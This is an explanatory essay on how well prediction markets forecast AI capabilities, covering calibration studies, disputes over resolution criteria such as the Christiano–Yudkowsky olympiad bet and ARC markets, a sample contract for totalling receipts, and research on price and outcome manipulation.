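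Traders were optimistic about an early launch at the end of 2022 and less so at the start of 2023. On 9 March, Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer said at an event that GPT-4's release was imminent, and the price jumped. OpenAI released the model within a week. The market was right by then, but mostly because it had passed on an executive's remark. (The employee also met people who claimed to be trading on inside information, one of whom lost heavily when the launch slipped.)

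In another market, traders bet on whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4. It was, but the price stayed at 50% to 60%. At 55%, the Brier score would be about 0.20, little better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The traders' uncertainty was reasonable because OpenAI had concealed the answer well, but the price was almost no more informative than an outsider's guess.

The market that tested an ability was on whether GPT-4 would solve the "Monty Fall" problem, a version of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the game-show host opens a door by accident, so switching doors gives the contestant no advantage. The price rose more steadily than perhaps any other the employee had seen, partly because Bing had answered correctly in its "precise" mode, but GPT-4 then got the problem wrong.

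Traders had reasonably expected GPT-4 to do at least as well as Bing, which turned out to be the same model. Commenters discussed whether Bing's settings or its hidden instructions made the difference. One of them got the right answer every time by asking GPT-4 whether it was sure and using its second reply. So the traders may have been right that the model could solve the problem but wrong about whether it would do so when first asked. One market can't establish how well Manifold forecasts abilities, but this one shows how a price can be wrong even when traders have tested the model.

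### The nearest real-money evidence

Le's study sorts Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a group called "Other", which makes up 42.5% of the markets, and Le doesn't analyse it separately.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) comes closer to AI questions, with a "Tech" category of 3,656 resolved Polymarket contracts. The category makes up 0.6% of the contracts in the study and isn't limited to AI. People who bought tech contracts for less than 10 cents and held them until they resolved would have lost about 19% of their money. Those who paid 90 cents or more would have gained about 0.8%. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias, and Page and Clemen also found it in Intrade contracts that were far from resolving.

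The errors are small in terms of probability. If the cheap contracts cost 5 cents on average, a 19% loss means about 4% of them paid out, rather than 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 42% to a gain of 4%, so the direction of the error is uncertain. When every contract counts equally, regardless of how much people spent on it, the loss is 21% and the interval excludes zero.

Whether buyers of cheap contracts lose or gain money on average can depend on how the contracts are grouped. Polymarket lists related contracts under one event, such as one contract for each company that might have the top AI model. Across all categories, buyers of cheap contracts lost an average of 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each event counted equally.

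A third study, the Princeton senior thesis *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), gives Polymarket an overall skill score of 0.398, with 0.264 for sports and 0.565 for politics. These scores aren't directly comparable with Manifold's 0.165 for AI, because the thesis uses daily prices from the whole time each market was open.

### What a good average leaves out

A single impressive Brier score, which supporters of prediction markets often cite, may not reflect any skill. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket*, for example, reports a score of 0.025 over 7,661 markets. But if 40 companies each have a contract on whether they will come first, someone who gives each a 2.5% chance will score 0.024 without knowing anything about them.

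Comparing platforms on such scores is also misleading, because the platforms host different questions. In *Calibration City*, the developer wasabipesto describes matching 931 markets from different sites that covered essentially the same questions. No site was best on every subject. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 points of the right answer, which is encouraging for questions that are close to being settled. Ryan Kidd, one of the project's funders, doubted that short markets that have already closed are much evidence about long-range AI questions, and wasabipesto agreed that past accuracy might not carry over.

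Ten resolved markets are too few to show whether a 70% price is accurate. Suppose ten markets each gave a 70% chance that a new model would pass a certain test, and seven resolved YES. That matches the price exactly, but if such events really happened only half the time, seven or more of the ten would still resolve YES in 17% of cases. Measuring the rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 independent markets priced near 70%, while Manifold's "llms" topic had 316 markets at all prices.

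Those markets aren't independent either, because one release can settle a dozen questions about launch dates, benchmarks and rankings. If markets come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n markets provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 316 "llms" markets would provide about as much information as 57 independent ones. When the Princeton thesis accounted for such groups, two of its results for particular time horizons were no longer statistically significant.

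Correlation also matters in an older dispute over forecasts on Metaculus, which isn't a market. Open Philanthropy summarises a March 2023 analysis that found the site less accurate on some AI questions than on its questions as a whole. Metaculus replied with results for all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no AI questions, on which the community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. It rejected the claim that this was "near chance", since always saying 50% would score 0.25. But always saying 50% is a weak baseline. If 32% of those questions had resolved YES, as on Manifold, always saying 32% would have scored 0.217, and the community's skill score would have been only about 0.05.

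Metaculus also ran a simulation in which perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions were too few to show whether the forecasts were well or badly calibrated. The simulation treated the questions as independent, and allowing for shared causes would probably widen the range of possible scores.

Average scores also barely reflect a forecaster's ability to foresee surprises. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance, scored so that lower is better. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10. Sudden jumps in what AI can do are rare events of this kind, so a site could miss every one and still have a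 good average.

Opposite errors can also cancel out, as Prieto found in the Metaculus tournament. If traders overrate a model on tasks that are easy for people and underrate it on hard ones, a calibration chart that combines all the tasks can still look perfect.

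## Disputes over resolution criteria and task difficulty

Calibration studies compare prices with outcomes, so they work only if people agree on the outcome, and on AI questions people often disagree. A model may solve the problem with a calculator, after the deadline, or at a cost that nobody thought to limit, and a trader who was right about what the model could do can then lose the bet.

### The price of an ambiguous question

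Suppose a contract pays if "an AI solves" a certain puzzle this year. Traders see a 60% chance that the resolver will read this strictly, as one answer from a model without help, and a 40% chance that the resolver will also accept an answer produced with a scaffold. They put the chance of success at 10% on the strict reading and 70% on the lenient one. The price should then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70%, or 34%, which is not the traders' estimate of success on either reading.

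The price can also move when nothing about the model has changed. If a comment from the resolver makes the lenient reading of the criteria 60% likely, the price rises to 46%. It would also rise to 46% if a new release lifted the chances of success under the strict and lenient readings to 20% and 85%, respectively. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which of these caused the rise.

The fair price also depends on how the resolver handles disputed cases. If traders see a 10% chance of success on the strict reading and a 70% chance on the lenient one, they expect a clear YES 10% of the time, a clear NO 30% of the time and a dispute the remaining 60%, because any success on the strict reading is also a success on the lenient one. If the resolver voids the disputed cases and returns the stakes, only the clear cases affect anyone's profit, and the fair price is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Manifold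 also lets a resolver settle a question at a percentage. If disputed cases pay 50%, the fair price is 40%.

An organiser can avoid most of these disputes by listing a separate contract for each reading of the criteria. An onlooker learns far more from separate prices of 10% and 70% than from a single price of 34%, and people who know about models can trade without guessing which reading the resolver will choose.

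### Who won the olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. In late 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, chose it as something to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

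Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn one "bit", log₂(16/8), if there was a gold. Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, log₂(92/84), if there wasn't.

Yudkowsky and Christiano based their terms on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that required developers to publish their system before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and restated his forecast as one about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's forecast still covered only systems built before the olympiad. They had therefore given odds on slightly different events, and neither cleared this up at the time.

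Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, a rule that favours YES. If each man independently had a 60% chance of accepting a borderline result, at least one would accept it 84% of the time, while both would accept it only 36% of the time.

Early in 2025, Manifold traders argued about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 olympiad problems. One thought it could if it had never seen the problems, because that would show the capability existed. Another replied that Christiano's wording required the model to have been built before the 2024 olympiad. Christiano then said that he would count only the 2025 contest.

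He later wrote much fuller rules, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. The main ones were:

- The AI gets 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- It submits a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit.
- Its developers fix the software and settings before they see the problems.
- They can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, though they may divide one attempt's computing power among a hundred approaches.
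- If they won't say how long the system ran, and it seems to need a great deal of computing, he assumes that it took too long.

Christiano estimated that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if developers could try the 2025 problems until the end of the year, so that part of the dispute made little difference to his forecast. Letting them try any past olympiad at any time would have raised it much more.

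In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported solving five of the six olympiad problems, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request. A commenter under Christiano's post thought that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the standards of the bet, but the Manifold price had already jumped to 93%. The market appears to have resolved YES. The timing question traders had debated hardly mattered, because both companies had attempted the 2025 problems under the normal time limit and reported their results within days.

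Manifold had earlier opened a version of this market with cash prizes, then closed it, telling users that the criteria weren't good enough. Closing it was probably wise. A trader had asked what would happen if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold, but nobody knew how long it had run and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky commented. The market's creator answered only that he would be very surprised if that happened.

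### How much help an AI may have

Google's 2024 system shows why the rules on help matter. It scored at silver level, but the blogger Simon Willison notes that people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and that the system took up to three days on some of them. A trader who read only the headline would have overestimated how close it was to winning the bet.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained this by imagining changes to the human contest. A team leader could give the students several days, rewrite the questions, let them use computers or work together, and hint at good approaches. The leader could also collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. With such changes, students who might not reliably reach bronze under the usual rules could reliably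 win gold.

Submitting the best of six students' solutions greatly improves the chance of submitting a correct one. If each student has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, at least one of the six solves it 88% of the time. The leader still has to recognise the right solution, which is harder with a proof than with a numerical answer.

Shortly after the June 2023 forecasts for the MATH benchmark resolved at 69.6%, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it run code. One of the benchmark's creators replied that this didn't count. Many competition problems ask for a number that a short script can find by trying a thousand options, so the script removes most of what the problem was meant to test. He had said so in a comment in early 2022, but a reader could find no such rule in the text of the Metaculus question. Another reader thought calculators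 should be allowed, because people will use models with tools.

The right rule depends on what the question is meant to find out. In this case, the rule was chosen in a comment that forecasters might never have read.

Ryan Greenblatt's work on the ARC puzzles led to a dispute because the market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* was unclear on three points. The title required more than 50% and the description at least 50%, and Greenblatt had reached about 50%. The creator referred traders to a leaderboard on which the best system scored 42%, but also said that the public puzzles counted, and Greenblatt's higher score came from those. Traders also disagreed about whether a script that collected about 8,000 programs per puzzle counted as "GPT4 solving" the puzzles. If each of these questions had an even chance of going Greenblatt's way, independently of the others, his result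 would have had a 12.5% chance of resolving the market YES.

The trader who objected most strongly to the script would have accepted puzzles converted into text, very detailed instructions, and repeated attempts with someone explaining the model's mistakes to it. But he thought the intelligence here came from the person who devised the strategy. His opponent answered that no script could have reached 50% on its own, and suggested settling the market at about 75%. Others wanted it voided. The creator repeated what he had said before the argument, that hybrid systems counted. He was right to stick to this ruling, because some people had already traded on it and changing it would have taken money from them.

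Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) excluded the companies' unreleased systems. The creator resolved it NO on 29 July, citing an evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. A trader pointed to a new paper that reported gold-level results from a public model. The creator replied that the paper's method gave the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He added that any model would solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them.

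That was partly a joke, but once the solutions are online, nobody can be sure that a prompt contains only general advice. He offered to pay YES bettors twice what they would have won if the same prompt and models also got gold or close to it on the 2026 problems. Like retesting a winning prompt on new A::B strings, testing on the 2026 problems would show whether the prompt had worked only because its authors knew the answers.

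### Limits on cost

Manifold's market *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* was about a prize for programs that ran under ARC Prize's rules. One trader had bet on NO while assuming that any laboratory's model could count. He then noticed that the title and description might not match, and asked whether only an open-source entry that spent about $50 on computing would qualify. Another trader confirmed this. The market resolved NO in December, on a winning score of 24%, and someone asked whether it might reopen for GPT-5.2, a commercial model that was not eligible for the prize.

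A bettor on another ARC market discovered the same restriction only when he became suspicious and read the rules. The price hadn't moved when xAI released its Grok 4 model. People who read prices without trading can use the same test. If a price doesn't move after news that seems decisive, the contract is probably about something narrower than its title.

A cost limit can be the most interesting part of a contract, for example to a shop that wants its receipts added up cheaply. It causes confusion when people quote the contract's price without mentioning the limit. A 10% chance that AI will reach 50% on ARC-AGI-2 this year can be a very different claim from a 10% chance that a $50 program will, as the gap between the prize winner and the unrestricted systems showed.

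### Rules that nobody finished writing

The creator of Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a model to beat GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks and said he would specify the number later, but never did. The missing number could have decided the result. If an open source model had a 60% chance of beating GPT-4 on each of ten benchmarks, independently, it would have an 83% chance of winning on at least five but only a 17% chance of winning on at least eight.

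Most of the argument was about "open source". The rules required a freely available codebase. Traders asked whether the creator also meant the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and whether the weights alone would be enough. Meta called its Llama models open source, while others insisted they were only "open weights". One trader said the whole market was a bet on whether Llama counted. Another thought the wording clearly ruled Llama out, but still placed an order in case the moderators disagreed. The creator had stopped replying, and the market resolved as N/A.

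The N/A resolution returned traders' mana, which was fair to them but left no record of who was right. N/A resolutions also make Manifold's calibration look better than it is. Expertium's analysis excluded every market that resolved N/A, so it left out some of the worst-written questions.

### Judging by eye

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that image models would soon be able to draw scenes with several specified details. They wrote five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and agreed to generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could produce at least one fully correct image for three of the five prompts. He claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim after readers disagreed with his judging. He claimed victory again in 2025 with pictures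 from a newer model.

The bet fixed the prompts, the number of images and the pass mark in advance, but it left open judgments such as whether a smear of red on a fox's muzzle is lipstick. These judgments can matter more than they seem to, because the model had ten chances at each prompt. If a lenient judge would accept one image in ten, the model passes a prompt 65% of the time and wins the bet 77% of the time. If a stricter judge would accept one in twenty, it wins only 32% of the time, even though the two judges disagree about just 5% of the images.

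Contracts that rely on press reports to settle a question still require judgement. Astral Codex Ten describes Polymarket's contracts on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, on which traders bet more than $100 million. He appeared in jackets that might or might not have counted as suits. Most news organisations at first avoided the word "suit" but later began to use it, so past rulings conflicted with current reporting. The voters changed sides several times before settling on NO. Contracts that depend on a "consensus in the AI research community", as the one on open models did, can run into the same problem.

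### Old tests and dormant sources

A question that stays open for years may depend on tests that people no longer run. Metaculus has a long-running question about the first "weakly general AI", a single system that must pass four tests. One is a conversation test of the kind required for a silver Loebner Prize, but that contest was last held in 2019. Another is the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, taken by a system with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. That condition made sense when researchers chose their training data by hand, but developers now train on so much of the internet that few could promise to meet it. The other two tests are working out what pronouns refer to and playing an old Atari game.

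When a system has to pass every test, the forecast depends mostly on the test it is least likely to pass. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of three tests by some date and a 40% chance of passing a fourth, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 34%. If the fourth chance is low only because nobody runs that test any more, the forecast is weak evidence of how general AI has become.

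A resolution source can also become outdated. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, which runs on Kaggle, as its sources. Neither gives credit to a company's private system. About 930 traders exchanged roughly $1 million on this contract, and NO sold for 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades, although OpenAI and Google had both announced gold-medal scores. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end*, a much smaller market with looser rules, resolved YES for mathematics within days of the announcements.

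Some traders had anticipated the difference. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one noted that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. Another guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI. If both groups of traders thought gold was 70% likely, the lower price implied about a 43% chance that a gold would also meet the extra condition. Anyone who averaged the two prices would have combined forecasts of different events.

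Polymarket kept the same sources for the following year's market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. YES traded at 82 cents in June, with only $6,000 in total trading. The price alone can't show whether these traders expected an open system to win or hadn't thought hard about the sources.

### Settings, harnesses and corrected tests

Contracts on the "best AI model" avoid many of these problems because they settle according to one table at a stated minute. But their rules differ, and not only on style control. Polymarket's contract for October 2025 used the Arena score and broke ties alphabetically by company. Its 2026 contract *Best AI model on June 20?* used rank instead. It broke ties by unrounded score and then by alphabetical order, which would put "claude-opus-4-6" ahead of "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".

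The newer tie-break is better because unrounded scores are far less likely to tie exactly, but a tiny lead still isn't meaningful. If two models score 1,500 and 1,498, each with a margin of error of 5 points either way, the contract pays in full on the higher one, even though there is about a 30% chance that voters actually prefer the lower one.

The June contract also said that Polymarket would add no models after opening, so a model released later that went straight to the top would count as "Other". A trader who expected Google to release a winner the following week would have had to buy "Other", and a chart of the named models' prices would not reflect that confidence. Combining prices from the 2025 and 2026 contracts also mixes two measures, one with style control and one without.

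The software used to run a test can matter even more. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves. A contract on whether Astra would reach 80% could have resolved as yes or no unless its rules named the harness. Similarly, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a contract on "METR's time horizon" would need to specify which one counts.

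Organisers also find mistakes in their tests. A trader on Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) reported that 8 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had changed within days of their release. In June 2026, the maintainers of FrontierMath issued a corrected version with 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 50. Suppose a model solved 40 of 50 problems, and a correction then removed seven that had been marked wrong only because the official answers were incorrect. The model's score would rise from 80% to 93% with the same answers.

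A contract should say which version of its source settles it and whether later corrections count. Kalshi's market on the size of the Oscars audience was to be settled by a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published one figure minutes after the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Kalshi kept to the first figure, which was consistent with the rules but wrong.

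### What counts as a hard task

Some market questions are about difficulty itself. Since people and models find different things hard, as the quizzes showed, question writers have to define "hard" with a number. The creator of the ARC benchmark market asked whether ARC Prize could make a new test that was "easy for humans but still hard for the best AIs". He required AI to score less than half the human level for three months after the announcement. Manifold traders put the chance at 82%.

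The human level still had to be settled. The creator first understood that at least two people had solved every puzzle, but he had no average. He then took a figure of 60% from a news report, which put the threshold for AI at half that, or 30%. A trader on the Manifold market about the ARC-AGI-2 prize had tried some of the puzzles himself and scored above 90%, which would put the threshold at about 45%. If human level means that somebody can solve each puzzle, it is 100%, and the threshold is 50%. All of these are defensible, but the test would count as "hard" for an AI that scored 40% only under the 45% and 50% thresholds.

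Christiano ran into a related difficulty when he tried to define the hardest olympiad problem. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving it, half his figure for a gold medal. To avoid picking the problem after seeing the paper, he committed to problem 6, the last one, or problem 3 in certain cases where problem 6 was geometry or algebra. One commenter pointed out that this rule could select a problem like number 3 from 2005, which has a one-line proof for suitable software. Another, who had served on the jury of a harder olympiad, said that juries don't mind if a problem can be solved by brute calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours, which is no obstacle for a computer.

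The gold medal was also an odd measure, because winning gold at any one of several olympiads can be much easier than being as good as a gold medallist. Christiano judged that the kinds of problem AI could solve by 2024 would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years, depending on which problems came up. Over the three olympiads that counted on Manifold, a system of that standard would have had a 27% to 49% chance of at least one gold.

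In 2025 the problems were kind to the machines. More than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that problem 6, which defeated them, was much harder than anything any system had solved. If that is right, the medal was weak evidence of progress, even though the bet was on a famous and well-defined event. (How the two companies did it, with general language models and no tools, may have been more informative, but none of the contracts paid on that.)

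In 2021, Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate the same week after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, although nothing about AI had changed. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Anyone writing or trading a question about a hard task can do the same check in an afternoon.

### Strict wording or a trusted judge

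The argument for strict wording is that traders can focus on predicting how the model will perform, without having to know or trust the person who resolves the market. For example, the Manifold market on the 2025 olympiad required the 2025 problems, the human time limit, no internet access and a report from reliable publications within a month. The creator chose a month to leave time for publication while limiting the risk that solutions would leak into a model's training.

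Traders still found gaps in the rules. They asked whether a combination of several models counted as one AI (it did) and whether the system could try each problem many times. The rules didn't answer the second question, but one trader sensibly answered that it depends on the type of proof. A computer can check formal proofs, so a billion attempts do no harm, but nobody will read ten informal ones, so the system has to choose which to submit.

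Strict resolution criteria are weakest when they are met or missed for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Polymarket's olympiad contract was quite precise about its sources, but its final price was useless as evidence about AI in 2025.

A good judge can deal with cases that nobody foresaw and that rules written in 2022 could hardly have spelled out. The man who resolved the market on public models could ask whether information about the solutions had reached the model, his concern from the start, and reject a result that arguably met the wording. Christiano promised to resolve an unclear case to his own probability that the proofs would have earned full marks, and to lean towards pessimism if the format was so strange that no human jury could have graded it.

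The drawback is that traders must predict how the judge will rule. Even an honest judge may lose interest, as the creator of the open-model market did, or may hold a position in the market. The problem is worse when more money is at stake and smaller if the judge publishes rulings early, because each ruling eliminates an interpretation that traders had to factor into the price. Christiano's statement helped a lot in this respect, though it came more than three years after the market's creator first quoted the bet.

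Strict wording is safer for a real-money market among strangers, provided the title is as narrow as the rules. A named judge with published principles will usually give a more meaningful answer when somebody might demonstrate an unusual ability in an unexpected way. Most contracts can use strict rules for foreseeable cases and a judge for the rest. Astral Codex Ten suggests that language models could help write the rules, since they can readily list pages of edge cases. That would be most useful before trading opens, while the creator can still change the wording without costing traders money.

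### A usable contract for the shoebox

Take the question "Will AI be able to do a shop's receipts by the end of 2027?" The bookkeeper could turn it into a contract like this:

| Point | Wording | Dispute it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each box has photographs of 40 till receipts in English, all legible to two human checkers. The answer is the sum of the printed totals, to the penny. | What "do the receipts" means |
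| Test | The judge keeps 200 unpublished boxes, in two rounds of 100. | Practice on the test, lucky wins |
| System | Any model, or combination of models, that the public can buy or download on the day of entry. | Private systems, "one AI" |
| Help | Calculators and code are fine. No internet, and no human input once the test starts. | Tools and hints |
| Attempts | One entry per team and one final answer per box. The system may produce many drafts and choose among them. | Reporting the best of many runs |
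| Limits | $2 and 30 minutes per box, at public prices. | Unlimited computing |
| Pass mark | At least 90 boxes right in each round. | "Reliably" |
| Dates | Entries close on 31 December 2027. The judge rules by 31 January 2028. | Late reports |
| Corrections | The judge fixes wrong answers and rescores before ruling. Later corrections change nothing. | Revised tests |
| Void | Fewer than three teams enter. | A NO that only means nobody tried |
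| Judge | A named accountant who may not trade. She publishes each ruling, and decides unforeseen cases by whether the system did the work unaided. | Gaps in the rules |

Requiring two rounds makes a lucky win much less likely. A system that gets 85% of boxes right passes one round 10% of the time and both about 1% of the time, so if ten teams enter such systems, the chance that one gets through is only about 9%. A system that gets 95% right passes both rounds about 98% of the time. The two rounds require 8,000 photographed receipts, which somebody has to collect and add up correctly. A sponsor who can't manage that should expect either more lucky winners or a less demanding claim.

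She could list a second contract that bans calculators and code but otherwise has the same terms. Any system that passes without these tools would also pass with them allowed, so the second contract's price should never be higher than the first's. If the first traded at 60 cents and the second at 25 cents, the difference would imply a 35% chance that systems can do the job only with tools.

The revised question leaves out part of the original. In a real shop, some receipts are torn or in other languages, and the bookkeeper also has to notice when one is missing. But a price of 60 cents now means fairly exactly that, if at least three teams try, there is about a 60% chance that one will show a publicly available system that totals nine boxes out of ten for no more than $2 each.

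## Manipulation and inside information

Traders can exploit even a carefully worded contract. Suppose a contract pays if a company's model leads Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, at noon on 31 December. An investor might buy YES shares to make the company look like the favourite. A trader who already owns YES shares might vote for the model repeatedly. An employee might buy YES shares after seeing the model's unpublished scores.

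The investor is engaging in price manipulation, which makes the price wrong. The voter is engaging in outcome manipulation. The price may then correctly predict which model will lead, but the lead is weaker evidence that the model is good. The employee makes the price more accurate but harms her employer and whoever sold her the shares.

### Pushing a price

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians used to bet on themselves to look more likely to win. An AI company looking for investors could have a similar motive, and so could a campaigner who wants people to believe that dangerous models are close.

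In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) tested this kind of manipulation in the laboratory. Each participant had only part of the information about an asset's value, and some had an extra incentive to push its price up. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders anticipated the biased offers and discounted them, so prices remained accurate. But traders in such experiments are usually students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can rarely run more than a handful of markets.

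Rasooly and Rozzi ran a far larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about AI, and randomly divided them into three groups. They bought YES in one group until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought NO in another until it had fallen by 5 points, and left the third alone. Each market had at least ten traders and cost no more than 200 mana to move by 5 points ($2 at the rate at which users could buy mana or donate it to charity).

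| Time after the trade | Average gap between the YES and NO groups | Share of the original gap left |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

A bet of $2 or less left a price off by nearly 3 points, on average, two months later. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 3 to 8 points. Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to stop after 30 days but added the 60-day measurement because the effect was still so strong.

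They repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. This time they moved each price by 4 points, which cost $15.72 on average and never more than $175. The gap shrank again but was still there six days later. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the play-money markets, though the sample was too small to be sure.

These results contradict a view Wolfers and Zitzewitz expressed in 2004, that manipulation has little effect on prices after a short transition. In one of the better-known earlier experiments, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on particular horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. But bettors who see similar races every week probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, whereas traders on a new AI question may have little idea.

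### Why small pushes last

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders who had equal amounts of money and whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. After an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, it moved only about 40% of the way back. Traders who thought the new price was too high bet against it, but they were cautious and had limited budgets. Prices recovered further when there were more traders or when the traders started with more similar beliefs. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price didn't recover at all.

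There is also very little money in correcting a small error. Take a market under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, and suppose the true chance is 50%. Whoever returns the price to 50% expects to gain exactly what the manipulator expects to lose:

| Price pushed from 50% to | Manipulator's expected loss, and corrector's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 55% | $0.50 |
| 80% | $22.3 |
| 95% | $83.0 |

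Pushing the price 5 points costs the manipulator 50 cents on average, and nobody will spend ten minutes investigating a price to earn that. In a market a hundred times as deep, correcting the same push would earn a trader about $50.

AI markets are also vulnerable because traders know insiders exist. If the price on a model's release jumps by 5 points for no visible reason, traders may suspect an employee has been buying and leave the price where it is. A manipulator can exploit this by trading as an employee would. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a very large push to be less convincing than a modest one, and think a real manipulator could do better than they did by making repeated bets of varying size.

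Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the others. Prices recovered by 47% where traders could also check a forecast for the same question on Metaculus, and by 23% elsewhere. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference was clearest for recent trading. Prices recovered by about 51% where people had traded in the previous 24 hours and by 19% where few or none had.

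The experiment excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 mana to move, so it can't show how long a price change would last in a contract with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect it might last even longer, because other traders would need more money to reverse it. That is possible, but those traders could also earn much more by reversing it. Their result applies more directly to thinly traded markets on what AI models can do.

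### How a manipulator can improve a price

A manipulator who trades at a bad price gives money away to other traders, who will look for such trades. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this formally. If other traders don't know which price the manipulator is aiming for, they allow for the average target, so it has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it increases the profits of traders who work to become informed.

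For example, suppose a trader sees a price of 80% and wonders whether somebody has pushed it there from 50%. Checking would take an hour of her time, which she values at $10. She gains nothing by checking if the price is right, but if it is false she can expect to gain about $22 in a market with b = 100, so checking is worthwhile only if she thinks there is at least a 45% chance of a push. With b = 1,000, she could expect to gain about $223, and a 4.5% chance would be enough. While checking, she may also learn something else that improves the price, so a market with manipulators can end up more accurate than one without.

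The argument is therefore much stronger for a presidential election than for a question about whether a model can add up receipts. In the thinly traded receipts market, no one would have a reason to investigate unless nearly half of all suspicious prices were false, so an occasional manipulator can expect to avoid investigation.

Hanson and Oprea's model is about the accuracy of prices, but people also have to believe prices for them to be useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on a market. The managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when there was none. A laboratory's safety team might ignore an accurate price of 80% because anyone could have moved it there by trading.

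### Betting on something you can change

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) consider a company whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. Employees who bet YES have a financial reason to help the project, and those who bet NO have a reason to hinder it. In the model, every trader with a stake makes some effort to change the result in their own favour. These efforts partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted.

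Traders' opposing efforts to influence the outcome rarely cancel out completely. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% tries harder, because a given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, which changes the probability most when the odds are nearly even. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 5% chance to only 9.5%. So the optimist tries harder when the price is below 50% and the pessimist tries harder when it is above, which pulls the chance of success towards 50%.

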